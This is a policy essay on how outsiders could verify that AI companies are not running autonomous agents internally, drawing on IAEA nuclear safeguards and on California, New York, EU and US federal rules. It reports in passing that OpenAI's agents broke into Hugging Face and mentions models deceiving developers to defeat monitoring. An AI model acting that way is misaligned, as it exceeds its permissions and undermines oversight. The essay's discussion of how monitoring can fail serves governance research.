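# Verifying that AI developers are not running autonomous agents internally

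## Internal AI agents and the difficulty of showing there are none

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, sell access to those models and also use them for their own work, both as tools and as agents. An AI tool answers a request and stops, leaving each next step to a person. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions without a person approving each one. Some proposals in AI governance call for a tool-only rule, which is a law, treaty or commitment that allows tools and forbids agents. Their supporters believe people are most likely to lose control of a system that acts on its own.

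Internal deployment is the use of an AI system for real work inside the company that developed it, such as writing the company's software or running its experiments. A tool-only rule that applied only to products would not cover this use, and the strongest systems tend to be used internally first. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expected developers to deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and thought that some might never be released. So the rule would have to cover internal use, and somebody outside the company would have to check that the company obeyed it. That person would be trying to confirm that no autonomous agents were running, at companies that in December 2026 openly run many of them.

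### The same model as tool and as agent

Suppose an engineer asks a model for a function that removes duplicate records from a log file. The model returns thirty lines of code. The engineer reads them, pastes them into the project, runs the tests, sees one fail and decides whether to ask again. The engineer took every step that had any effect, so the model served as a tool.

At seven in the evening the same engineer writes a short program, starts it and goes home. In outline it looks like this:

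```
history = ["Make the data loader twice as fast. Keep all tests passing."]
repeat until the model reports that it has finished:
    command = model(history)
    result  = run(command)
    add command and result to history
```

When the model works as an agent, the program sends it the goal, and the model replies with a command, perhaps one that opens a file. The program runs the command, adds the result to the record and sends the whole record back. The next reply might change a line of code and the one after it might run the tests, and this can go on for several hundred rounds. By morning, the company's shared code repository holds a rewritten data loader that nobody watched the model write.

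The model did not change between the afternoon and the evening. Its weights, the numbers set by training that determine its replies, are the same file on the same machines, and the chips do the same kind of calculation. The difference is permission to run commands and a loop of a few lines of code, which any engineer at an AI company could write in minutes. Some models are much more reliable than others over hundreds of steps, so an inspector could learn what a model is capable of by examining it, but not how the company uses it.

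Developers went from using chatbots to using autonomous agents within a few years. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, describes this change at the company. Between 2023 and 2025, staff copied snippets from a chatbot into their text editors. They then began using agents that wrote and edited code on their own, sometimes whole files at a time. Today's agents also run the code and hand hours of work to other agents.

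The line between a tool and an agent can also blur in practice. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can merge its changes under step-by-step human review or nearly autonomously, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. By the definition above, it is a tool when a person approves each step, whatever its maker calls it, and an agent otherwise. If an engineer leaves the review on but approves every step without reading it, Claude Code is still a tool on paper but is in practice very like an agent. There is reason to expect this to happen often, since *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study that the company published about its own workforce, found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Checking only the finished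 result does not make the agent a tool either, because the agent still chose all the steps that led to it.

### Which definition of internal deployment a verifier needs

The definition of internal deployment given above is deliberately broader than the usual one. Stix and colleagues, whose report set the term for much of the later literature, apply it to a system "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, use almost the same words but add that the system must be in operation, doing tasks and producing value, which distinguishes deployment from development.

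In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) drop the word "exclusively" and count any model that a developer uses for "privileged tasks", even if customers can also buy it. These are tasks that materially shape the developer's AI research, development work or operational infrastructure. They list AI research, machine learning engineering, training data generation, model evaluations, safety research and the upkeep of core systems. They include models sold to customers because the questions that matter, such as how much autonomy a model has and what controls surround it, are the same either way. They propose the separate term "unreleased models" for those that nobody outside the company can use, and agree that such models carry risks of their own.

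Read literally, the exclusive-use definitions miss the most common case, in which a developer internally uses an agent it also sells to the public. Kwon and Casper open their paper with the example of Anthropic using Claude Code on its private codebase, but Anthropic also sells Claude Code publicly. The definitions can be defended because both refer to a "system", which Stix and colleagues take to include the prompts and databases around a model as well as its weights. On that reading, the public model plus access to Anthropic's private code is a distinct system that only Anthropic can use. But a developer that wanted to escape the rule could keep disputing where one system ends and the next begins. It could also give a few customers access to the system, which would then no longer be exclusive.

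A verifier would therefore do better with the test that Charnock and colleagues propose, which depends on the work being done, regardless of who else has access. That test is still too narrow for a tool-only rule, because "privileged tasks" leave out ordinary business. According to Wilmers and colleagues, Anthropic closes more sales per representative and processes more contracts as agents spread through the company. A rule against agents would cover this work even though it isn't AI research, and an exemption for office work would give every developer a lawful reason to keep agent software running on its network.

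A rule that covered only a developer's own systems would leave another gap, because it would permit agents bought from other companies. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*, citing Business Insider, reports that some Google DeepMind employees may use Claude Code, a competitor's product. Charnock and colleagues' wording, "within labs", would cover that use because it refers to where models are deployed.

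### How far developers already rely on internal agents

Google DeepMind's figures are the most informative because they separate how much code AI writes from how much it writes without human intervention. By September 2026, AI was making 91.3% of the lab's code changes, but only 11.9% of its merge requests (proposals to add a finished change to the shared code) counted as fully autonomous. In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, made corrections over several rounds, or rewrote core modules by hand. The figures appear in *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu.

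Some of the 88.1% may be tool use, but the figure could also include agent activity, because "fully autonomous" here means that a person gave fewer than three rounds of instruction. A change that took four rounds counts as human-steered even if the system ran commands unattended for an hour in each round, and by the definition above, the system would be acting as an agent during each of those hours. DeepMind chose this threshold for its own purposes, and a tool-only rule would use a different one, so nobody could work out from these figures how much of the lab's activity would have to end.

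Google reports that, across the company, AI generated 25% of new code in October 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% in 2026, with engineers reviewing the output. The Decoder quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on a shift to "agentic workflows".

Anthropic has published more than anyone else about its internal use of AI. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code entering the company's production codebase in the second quarter of 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025, according to The Decoder. The company's leadership put the share above 90% when counting scripts and experimental code. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. In September, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads'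 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Leading research and development seems much closer than writing code to what a tool-only rule would forbid.

Less evidence is available for OpenAI. Huxiu puts the share of code changes made by AI at between 80% and 90% for both OpenAI and Anthropic. In January, Fortune (2026) quoted an OpenAI researcher who posts under the name Roon as saying "100%, I don't write code anymore". Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that its research team used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug Codex's own training run.

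The effect of all this on productivity is disputed, partly inside the companies. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, but the company concedes that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Its staff reported a fourfold average gain from one model, Mythos Preview, as Charnock and colleagues note. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some components are becoming automated while humans remain involved. On November 29, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to design, train and debug their successors, as a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief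 credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements could both be true, since a lab can rely heavily on AI and still find that the whole process runs at about its old pace. But an outsider who saw only the report would have a very different picture of the lab from one who saw only Kavukcuoglu's remark.

A more basic problem for a verifier is that the headline percentages measure only how much of the code AI wrote. A company whose engineers pasted in chatbot snippets all day could reach 90% without using agents. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report how long their models typically run without a person steering them, whether seconds, minutes, hours or days. That duration bears directly on whether a developer is complying with a tool-only rule, and it can't be inferred from the share of code AI wrote.

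The figures also come from companies with a motive to make them large. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claimed that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* pointed to incentives to make an earlier prediction look true and AI progress look fast. Under a tool-only rule, the same companies would want their reliance on agents to look small, and the public would lose the voluntary disclosures that nearly everything in the last few paragraphs is based on.

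### Why internal use is the hardest case

Under a tool-only rule, a developer would presumably file a declaration, a formal statement telling an overseer which AI systems it runs and why. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it omits nothing the rule covers. A developer that says it has no internal agents has in effect filed an empty list, with no entries to check, so the dispute is entirely about whether the list is complete.

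The verifier is looking for undeclared use, meaning activity that the rule covers but that is missing from the declaration. Several features of internal deployment make this activity hard to find, and products share some of those features.

When a company sells an AI system, users complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors analyse it. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use generates no such signals, and that information leaves the company only when the company chooses to release it. They describe the result as circular, because a regulator needs information to know where to look, and only oversight could compel the company to provide it. Products avoid this problem almost entirely, because an overseer could open an account, give the product a long task and watch whether it stops after one answer. The exception would be a confidential sale to a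 single client, which might stay as hidden as internal use. Stix and colleagues also expect competition to push companies towards offering less to the public and keeping more for themselves, which would reduce the outside signals as internal use grew.

Internal agents can also run on the same resources as permitted work. The overnight program in the example above used a lawful model on lawful chips, and the engineer who started it was an ordinary employee, so an inspector looking for a forbidden object would find none. An agent does leave traces, such as logs full of commands at four in the morning, but the developer keeps the logs. It may also be unclear what to count. Kwon and Casper describe internal setups in which one AI system calls others, changes the code they depend on and launches training runs, until it becomes hard to say where "the system" ends.

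Products present this difficulty too. A customer can turn a plain question-and-answer service into an agent within a day by wrapping it in the same short loop, without the developer's help. In that case, though, the developer is a second party who can see the requests and has no particular reason to hide them. When the agent runs inside the company, the developer holds the records and is also the party under suspicion.

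Timing is also a difficulty, because product regulation relies on a launch date before which a regulator can ask for tests, and internal systems have no launch date. Their developers can retrain them on company data and connect them to other systems gradually, with no customers asking for a stable version. Charnock and colleagues accept that there is probably no natural moment to report, and propose a report every 90 days or after any significant change, whichever comes sooner. This seems reasonable for describing a year-round practice, but it would do little against an agent that runs for one night, which could start the day after an inspection and finish long before the next.

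Amodei's proposal of November 30, 2026 faces the same obstacle. Huxiu reports that he asked the US Congress to impose a freeze of 60 to 90 days on newly trained breakthrough models, during which a developer could not use them to build their successors. The freeze would start when training ends, which also happens inside the company. The problem is milder for products. Developers do alter hosted models without announcing it, but a launch is public and paying customers notice when a model's behaviour changes.

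It is also hard to distinguish testing an agent from using one. Any workable tool-only rule would probably have to let developers test whether a model can act as an agent, since otherwise nobody would know which models were dangerous in that role. But testing an agent on a real problem produces real work. In April 2026 Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine agents ran an AI safety research project from start to finish, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing results on a common forum. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the agents closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, compared with 23% for two human researchers working for a week. The project was both an experiment on agents and safety research done by agents. A developer could label many more such projects "testing" and keep the results. Kwon and Casper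 find a similarly unclear boundary around the research exemptions in current laws. The question seldom comes up with products, because a system that does jobs for paying customers is in use, though a long free trial for selected firms might be slightly less clear.

Finally, a developer could gain a lot by cheating. Stix and colleagues argue that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour an AI company has. A company that automates their work gets better models, which automate more of the work, and they describe the result as a "winner takes all" dynamic in which the leader pulls further ahead. It is unclear how strong this effect is today. Google's October finding of no significant acceleration counts against it, and Huxiu argues that chip supply, the months a training run takes and the difficulty of checking new ideas will keep holding it back. For verification, though, a developer's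 belief about the gain matters as much as its true size, and Kavukcuoglu's remark suggests that at least one lab's leadership believes it is substantial.

Running the agents costs little. The nine agents in Anthropic's demonstration worked a total of 800 hours on about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 per agent-hour. A company that spends billions on chips could easily hide that amount in its accounts.

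Developers have a stronger temptation to run a forbidden internal agent than to sell a forbidden product, because they can benefit from the agent in secret. A product earns nothing until people hear about it, and then the overseer can hear about it too. Writing about the disclosure of a lawful practice, Charnock and colleagues judge that developers have only weak incentives to mislead in their reports, since what they publish stays on record and regulators can hold them to it later. Under a tool-only rule, however, a developer that truthfully reported an internal agent would be admitting a violation.

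## How nuclear inspectors conclude that nothing is undeclared

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they keep the promise, using what it calls safeguards. For some countries, the IAEA draws a "broader conclusion", which its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines as a finding that all nuclear material in the state "remains in peaceful activities". The finding covers the whole country, including places that no inspector has visited, so it is probably the closest precedent for a finding that a company is not running autonomous agents internally.

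### From the declaration to the material balance

A state starts by declaring all its nuclear material and giving the agency the design of every nuclear facility. Inspectors check that each building matches its design and then keep an account of the material inside. Periodically the operator measures everything on hand, and the inspectors work out whether any has gone missing:

```
material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock
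```

Reactor fuel comes in assemblies that inspectors can count, so the count should match the records exactly. In plants that handle powders and liquids, the measured amount almost never matches the records exactly, because every measurement has some error. Inspectors then have to decide whether the difference is too large for measurement error to explain.

Inspectors also need to know how much material matters. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium or, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of the fissile isotope uranium-235. Uranium is highly enriched if at least 20% of its atoms are uranium-235.

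Suppose a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel begins the year with 200 kg, receives 800 kg and ships 750 kg. It should have 250 kg left, but the operator measures 247 kg, so 3 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 1% at this type of plant, which gives a standard deviation of about 8 kg on the 800 kg received. A common test raises an alarm only when the gap exceeds three standard deviations, or 24 kg, so measurement error could easily account for the missing 3 kg.

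Suppose the state had secretly removed 8 kg, enough for a bomb. The measured gap would exceed 24 kg only about 2% of the time. Even if the state had removed 24 kg, the chance of an alarm would be one in two. The detection threshold, the smallest violation that a method would probably catch, is therefore a little over 24 kg, or three significant quantities. Better measurement lowers this threshold. At a plant making plutonium fuel, where the expected uncertainty is 0.5%, it would be about 12 kg for the same flow. The agency could also set the alarm at two standard deviations, but then about one balance in 22 would look suspicious even when nothing had been removed.

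A state might instead falsify its records, so that the books balance while some containers are empty. To catch this, inspectors measure a random sample of the containers. The agency's formula for the sample size is n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), where N is the number of containers, D is the number the state would have to empty and β is the acceptable chance of missing all of them. If 100 containers each hold 2 kg of plutonium, the state would have to empty four to get 8 kg. For a 90% chance of picking at least one of the four, inspectors would have to measure 44 containers.

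To avoid repeating these measurements at every visit, inspectors close measured containers with seals that show tampering and leave cameras running in the storerooms. As long as the seals are intact and the cameras keep working, the agency has what it calls "continuity of knowledge" and can rely on the last measurement. In 2025 it verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). A broken seal does not prove that anyone took anything, so inspectors measure again to check.

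All of this work tests whether a declaration is correct, but it does much less to show that the declaration is complete. Inspectors draw their random sample from the declared list, so the sample can't include a container missing from that list. They also can't calculate a material balance for a plant they don't know about.

### Iraq and South Africa

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. During the 1980s, inspectors visited its declared research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year, and the declared fuel was there each time. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. They uncovered a large secret weapons programme, which included a plant at Tarmiya for enriching uranium with electromagnets. Some of the secret work had gone on at Tuwaitha, in buildings close to the ones inspectors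 had been visiting.

Iraq's agreement formally covered all its nuclear material, whether declared or not. But standard agreements limit routine inspections to agreed points within declared facilities, and the agency had mostly inspected only what states listed. Its inspectors missed the programme even though they had done their job at Tuwaitha.

South Africa posed the opposite problem, because it had run a real weapons programme and said it had ended it. It joined the treaty in July 1991 and declared its material that autumn. The IAEA's member states asked the agency to check that the declaration was complete, which was difficult because South Africa had enriched uranium for years without full inspection. In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty.

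The inspectors now had to find out whether the government had kept back a weapon or some of the uranium. They used old operating records from the enrichment plant at Valindaba to estimate how much highly enriched uranium it could have produced, and compared the estimate with the declared stock. The government also let them visit sites not on its list and talk to people who had worked on the weapons. Later in 1993 the agency reported that it had found no indication that the declaration was incomplete. This finding was weaker than proof, because nobody can reconstruct years of production to the last kilogram, but it was much more than inspectors could have said about Iraq in 1990.

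### Looking for what the state left out

The discoveries of the early 1990s led the IAEA to start a reform programme in 1993, and in 1997 its board approved a model for the Additional Protocol, an agreement that a state can accept on top of its basic one. Besides its nuclear material, a state with the protocol must declare its uranium mines, its fuel-related research, the buildings on its nuclear sites and the factories that make certain equipment. If it has nothing to report under a heading, it is supposed to write "nothing to declare". A state that hides something is therefore more likely to have made a false statement, whereas before it could have said nothing.

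Under the protocol, inspectors can visit places that routine inspections don't cover, generally with 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a site for an inspection, they can ask to see any other building there with two hours' notice, or sometimes less. The agency is not allowed to use this right to check everything mechanically, and the state can ask for "managed access", such as covering commercially sensitive equipment. But these arrangements must not stop inspectors from doing what is needed to give credible assurance that nothing undeclared is there.

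Inspectors often take environmental samples on these visits. Two people wipe surfaces with very clean cotton cloth and send the cloth to a laboratory, where analysts pick out particles about a micrometre across and measure which isotopes they contain. An operator who claims to make reactor fuel at 5% enrichment would have trouble explaining particles at 60%. Particles can also remain long after the work has ended. Inspectors found uranium particles at several undeclared places in Iran. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), these places had belonged to a secret nuclear programme until the early 2000s. More than two decades later, Iran still had not given a technically credible explanation.

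The agency also gathers information that the state does not control. It reads scientific papers, patents and trade records, buys satellite images (more than 2,800 in 2025, according to Xinhua), and accepts information from other governments, including intelligence. These sources make up a small part of what the agency uses, but inspectors can use them to decide where to ask for access.

Finally, the agency evaluates the state as a whole. Its analysts list the steps in each technically plausible way the state could obtain one significant quantity of weapons material, and plan their monitoring around those steps. They can draw the broader conclusion if they find no indication that the state has diverted declared material, that it has made undeclared material at declared facilities, or that it has undeclared material or activities anywhere else.

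The IAEA accepts that it cannot provide absolute assurance that a state has nothing undeclared. A finding of "no indications" is only as reliable as the search behind it, and before 1991 the agency had no indications of Iraq's undeclared nuclear program. It must now be able to search more extensively before it will conclude that nothing is undeclared.

In its report for 2025, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 states, according to a statement to its board by the EU (2026). It was still evaluating another 63 states that had both a full safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol. The year before, it was still evaluating 61 such states and limited its conclusion for them to declared material. The agency therefore concludes that a state's declaration is correct long before it concludes that the declaration is complete.

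The EU statement confirms that the IAEA now draws no conclusion at all about some states that claim to have almost no nuclear material. An older type of agreement suspends these states' duty to file an initial report, along with some of the agency's rights to verify. According to a report to the IAEA's 2025 General Conference, this badly weakens the agency's ability to draw a sound conclusion. A developer that filed an empty list of internal agents and allowed no further checks would be in much the same position as these states.

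### When inspectors lose track

The agency reports its conclusions every year. A state can go without the broader conclusion even when nobody suspects it of cheating. In 2025 the agency again could not draw that conclusion for Ukraine, because the war prevented inspectors from verifying some of the material Ukraine had declared. The EU noted that the inspectors had found nothing there to suggest a proliferation concern.

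Iran is a much more serious case. Inspectors lost access to its enrichment sites when Israel and then the United States bombed them in June 2025. The agency estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, roughly ten significant quantities, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026), but as of mid-November 2026 they still had not seen it.

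A year after the bombing, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reported that the agency could no longer give the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium, or confirm whether enrichment had stopped. It also had no current figure for Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, because since February 2021 inspectors had been shut out of the workshops that make them. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in the same month, and the agency says it cannot give credible assurance about undeclared activities until Iran applies it again.

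Inspectors can learn little from a declaration without access to the site. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning, and they have never seen the plant. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

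### How much of this would work for software agents

The administrative parts of nuclear safeguards would transfer fairly easily to AI. A developer could file a declaration with a separate line for coding, research, sales and every other kind of work, and write "nothing to declare" on each line where it ran no agents. Inspectors could arrive at two hours' notice, and managed access could protect trade secrets such as model weights. An overseer could copy the IAEA's path analysis by listing the ways a developer might run an agent, such as on its own chips, on rented chips or through a competitor's product, and asking which ones anyone would notice. The overseer would also have only a few companies to watch, whereas the IAEA works in about 190 states.

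The material balance has no direct counterpart in AI, because it relies on plutonium not appearing or vanishing by itself. If 8 kg leaves a storeroom, it must be somewhere else. Running a model as an agent does not change the stock of models. But the chips are physical and countable, so an overseer could try similar arithmetic on them, as "Accounting for a developer's computing power" explains.

Seals work for a related reason. If a seal on a container of plutonium is intact, nobody is using that plutonium anywhere else. An intact seal on a server that holds a model's weights would not prove that the weights aren't in use elsewhere, because the developer might have copied them to another server first. An overseer would have to know about every copy, which is again the problem of completeness.

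Environmental sampling is probably the nuclear inspection method that AI inspectors would miss most. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or material close to weapons grade, much as the same AI model can run as a tool or an agent. But centrifuges leave dust that shows what they made, and a state can't easily remove every particle. An agent's main traces are its logs, which the developer could delete. Code written by the agent would remain, but inspectors couldn't tell from it whether a person had approved each step. Tamper-resistant logs would help, but a developer could still run agents on machines without them.

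Nuclear inspectors can also base their limits and schedules on physics. They use the significant quantity to decide how small a theft they need to catch, and the time needed to turn material into bomb parts to decide how often to look. The IAEA puts that time at 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months for uranium enriched to less than 20%. An AI model can become an agent within minutes, which is too fast for any inspection schedule, and anyone who wanted to exempt small violations would have to pick a limit without much help from physics.

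An overseer of AI agents would also have less chance than nuclear inspectors of recovering after a gap in monitoring. If Iran let the inspectors back in, they could look for the uranium, weigh it and compare the result with the old figure. The centrifuges would be harder, because the inspectors would need to work out how many Iran had built since 2021. An overseer that lost access to a developer's systems for a month could read whatever logs the developer produced afterwards, but it would have no stockpile to check them against and might have nothing else to measure.

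South Africa is the most encouraging precedent for a developer that already runs agents and says it has stopped, because it convinced inspectors that it had ended an existing programme. But the inspectors there could compare the plant's records with uranium that still existed, and the plant had closed. A developer that gave up agents would keep running its models and chips for permitted work. Opening its records and letting its staff talk, as South Africa did, would provide good evidence about the past, but the overseer would still have to keep checking what the same machines were doing.

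## What current laws make developers report about internal use

The main laws on the most capable AI models, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, require some reporting on the risks of internal use. They don't forbid internal agents or make a company list the AI systems it runs for its own work, so developers file nothing as complete as a state's nuclear declaration. As of December 2026, developers have to follow only the Californian and European rules, because the New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027. A bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would add a federal evaluation programme.

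### Risk summaries in California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. A model used only inside the company therefore doesn't require a transparency report. However, the developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of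 any such assessment every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model escaping its developer's control. A developer that thought its agents might do this would have to discuss them. But it would not have to say how many agents it runs, for how long or on what work, and it would have little reason to mention agents that process sales contracts. The words "any assessment" also let the developer decide how often to make assessments. If it made none in a quarter, it would have nothing to summarise, although it might be breaking its own framework.

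SB 53 gives nobody the right to check companies' summaries. Kwon and Casper point out that the office receives no evaluation data, methods or raw incident logs, so it has to rely on each company's description. The California Legislature required the office to review incident reports but not the summaries. It also exempted the summaries from public-records requests and limited access to staff with a specific need to know. These limits protect trade secrets but also prevent outside researchers from spotting mistakes.

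California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The form asks whether the incident was associated with internal use. An incident qualifies only if somebody was hurt, if a catastrophic risk led to actual harm, or if a model, outside a test designed to provoke deception, deceived its developer to defeat monitoring in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold.

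### What New York changed before its law took effect

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says that version required developers to hire an independent third party to audit their safety protocols every year and to make unredacted protocols available to the state's homeland security division and attorney general.

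Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, which repeals the original article and replaces it with text modelled on SB 53. Its sections on transparency and reporting, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), omit the annual audit and the access to unredacted protocols. Kwon and Casper found that the bill has no independent verification mechanism. They wrote in January, before the signing, but their section references match the amended version, so the finding still applies.

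From January 2027, large developers will send a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services much the same summaries as they send California. The differences mostly favour the regulator. A developer that wants a slower schedule needs the office's agreement. The office may share summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. Developers must report a critical safety incident, which New York defines as California does, within 72 hours.

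New York's RAISE Act also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and to renew the statement every two years. According to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the statement lists the company's identity and contact details, plus its ownership if it is privately or closely held. It includes nothing about the company's internal systems. The law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

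The department's rulemaking power may prove the most useful part of the statute. According to the law firm Wiley's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the new office has this authority. The office could presumably use it to clarify some of what the statute leaves vague.

### The undefined word "extensively"

Both state laws require the developer's framework to cover how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper ask whether the word refers to how long or how much the company uses the model, how deeply it connects the model to other systems, or how much it relies on the results.

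Suppose a developer with a staff of several thousand gives a new model to 20 researchers for a month, and between them they run 300 agents for ten hours every night. The developer could honestly describe this as limited testing because so few people are involved. But the agents work 90,000 hours in 30 nights, which is about 45 years of full-time human work, so a regulator could just as honestly call it extensive use.

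Kwon and Casper treat the word as the threshold at which duties for internal use begin. That reading seems too broad, because the word appears only in the passage about reviewing assessments, while the duty to send summaries refers only to "internal use". A developer could therefore use the vague wording to put off a review, but not to stop sending summaries. A tool-only rule would need to be much more precise, since a single overnight run might break it.

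### The European dispute over "own use"

The EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks, began to apply in August 2025. A Code of Practice sets out how developers that sign it can comply. It is unclear whether the EU rules cover a model that a developer uses only internally.

The EU AI Act applies when a company "places on the market" an AI system or model, or "puts into service" an AI system. Article 3(11) defines putting into service to include supplying a system "for own use". On a plain reading, a company that sets up a coding agent for its own engineers in Dublin has put a system into service. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings of Article 2 under which the Act covers internal deployment, and tests them against the likely objections.

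The Act's duties for the most capable models may cover internal agents, even though the Act refers to models only as being placed on the market. Kwon and Casper cite Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, under which a model should count as placed on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An agent is a model connected to tools and company data, so it would usually count as such a system.

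But the same recital makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. An agent that files expense claims would fall under this exception. An agent that writes the code of the company's next product probably would not, although the developer could argue that the agent was not essential because its engineers could have written the code without it. Recitals guide courts in reading a law but do not bind them.

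Another objection is that the research exemptions may cover internal agents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, and Article 2(6) excludes systems built and used only for scientific research. Kwon and Casper, drawing on Pistillo, think that neither should cover agents that speed up commercial model development. The Article 2(8) exemption ends once the company puts the agent to work. Article 2(6) fits systems such as those built purely to study AI safety, not agents a company uses to improve its products. This seems the better reading, but it is untested. A developer could also argue that agents serving its staff in San Francisco are not in service in the EU.

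If the developer also sells the model in Europe, most of this dispute no longer matters, because the model is already on the market. The Code then requires the developer to assess serious risks "along the entire model lifecycle". The developer must send the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, a high-level description of its safety processes and a detailed report on the model. It must update the report when the model's capabilities change materially, and the Code lists "access to additional tools" as one possible cause of such a change. An agent needs such access, so the Code comes closer than either state law to requiring developers to report on agents. But the developer judges whether a change is material. For a model that stays internal, the developer does not have to send the detailed report, and the office would see only the high-level description and any serious incidents.

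The European Commission has more power to check on developers than the American states. Since August 2, 2026, it has had to use its enforcement tools for general-purpose models, as Uuk notes in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*. Articles 91 and 92 of the Act let it demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model, using outside experts if it wishes.

### The federal bill and a circular problem

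Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on September 29, 2025. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless Congress passes it first. The bill would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a new evaluation programme at the US Department of Energy and to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, which is far more than any state can ask for under SB 53 or RAISE. The department would send Congress updated plans once a year, but developers would have no regular duty to report on internal use.

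The bill's main sanction is a ban on deploying a system without complying, and "deploy" means giving access to people "outside the custody of the developer". The ban would therefore not affect a company that used its system only internally.

Kwon and Casper describe a deeper, circular problem. A regulator normally has to establish that an activity falls within its jurisdiction before it can demand information, judge whether the company is complying and punish it if not. For an internal AI system, jurisdiction depends on the computing power used to train it, its capabilities and what the company uses it for. Only the company knows these facts, and the regulator can't demand them until it has jurisdiction. Under the bill, a company could run a powerful system for years in breach of its duty to take part. Kwon and Casper think nobody would find out unless an employee reported it or the company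 eventually released the system.

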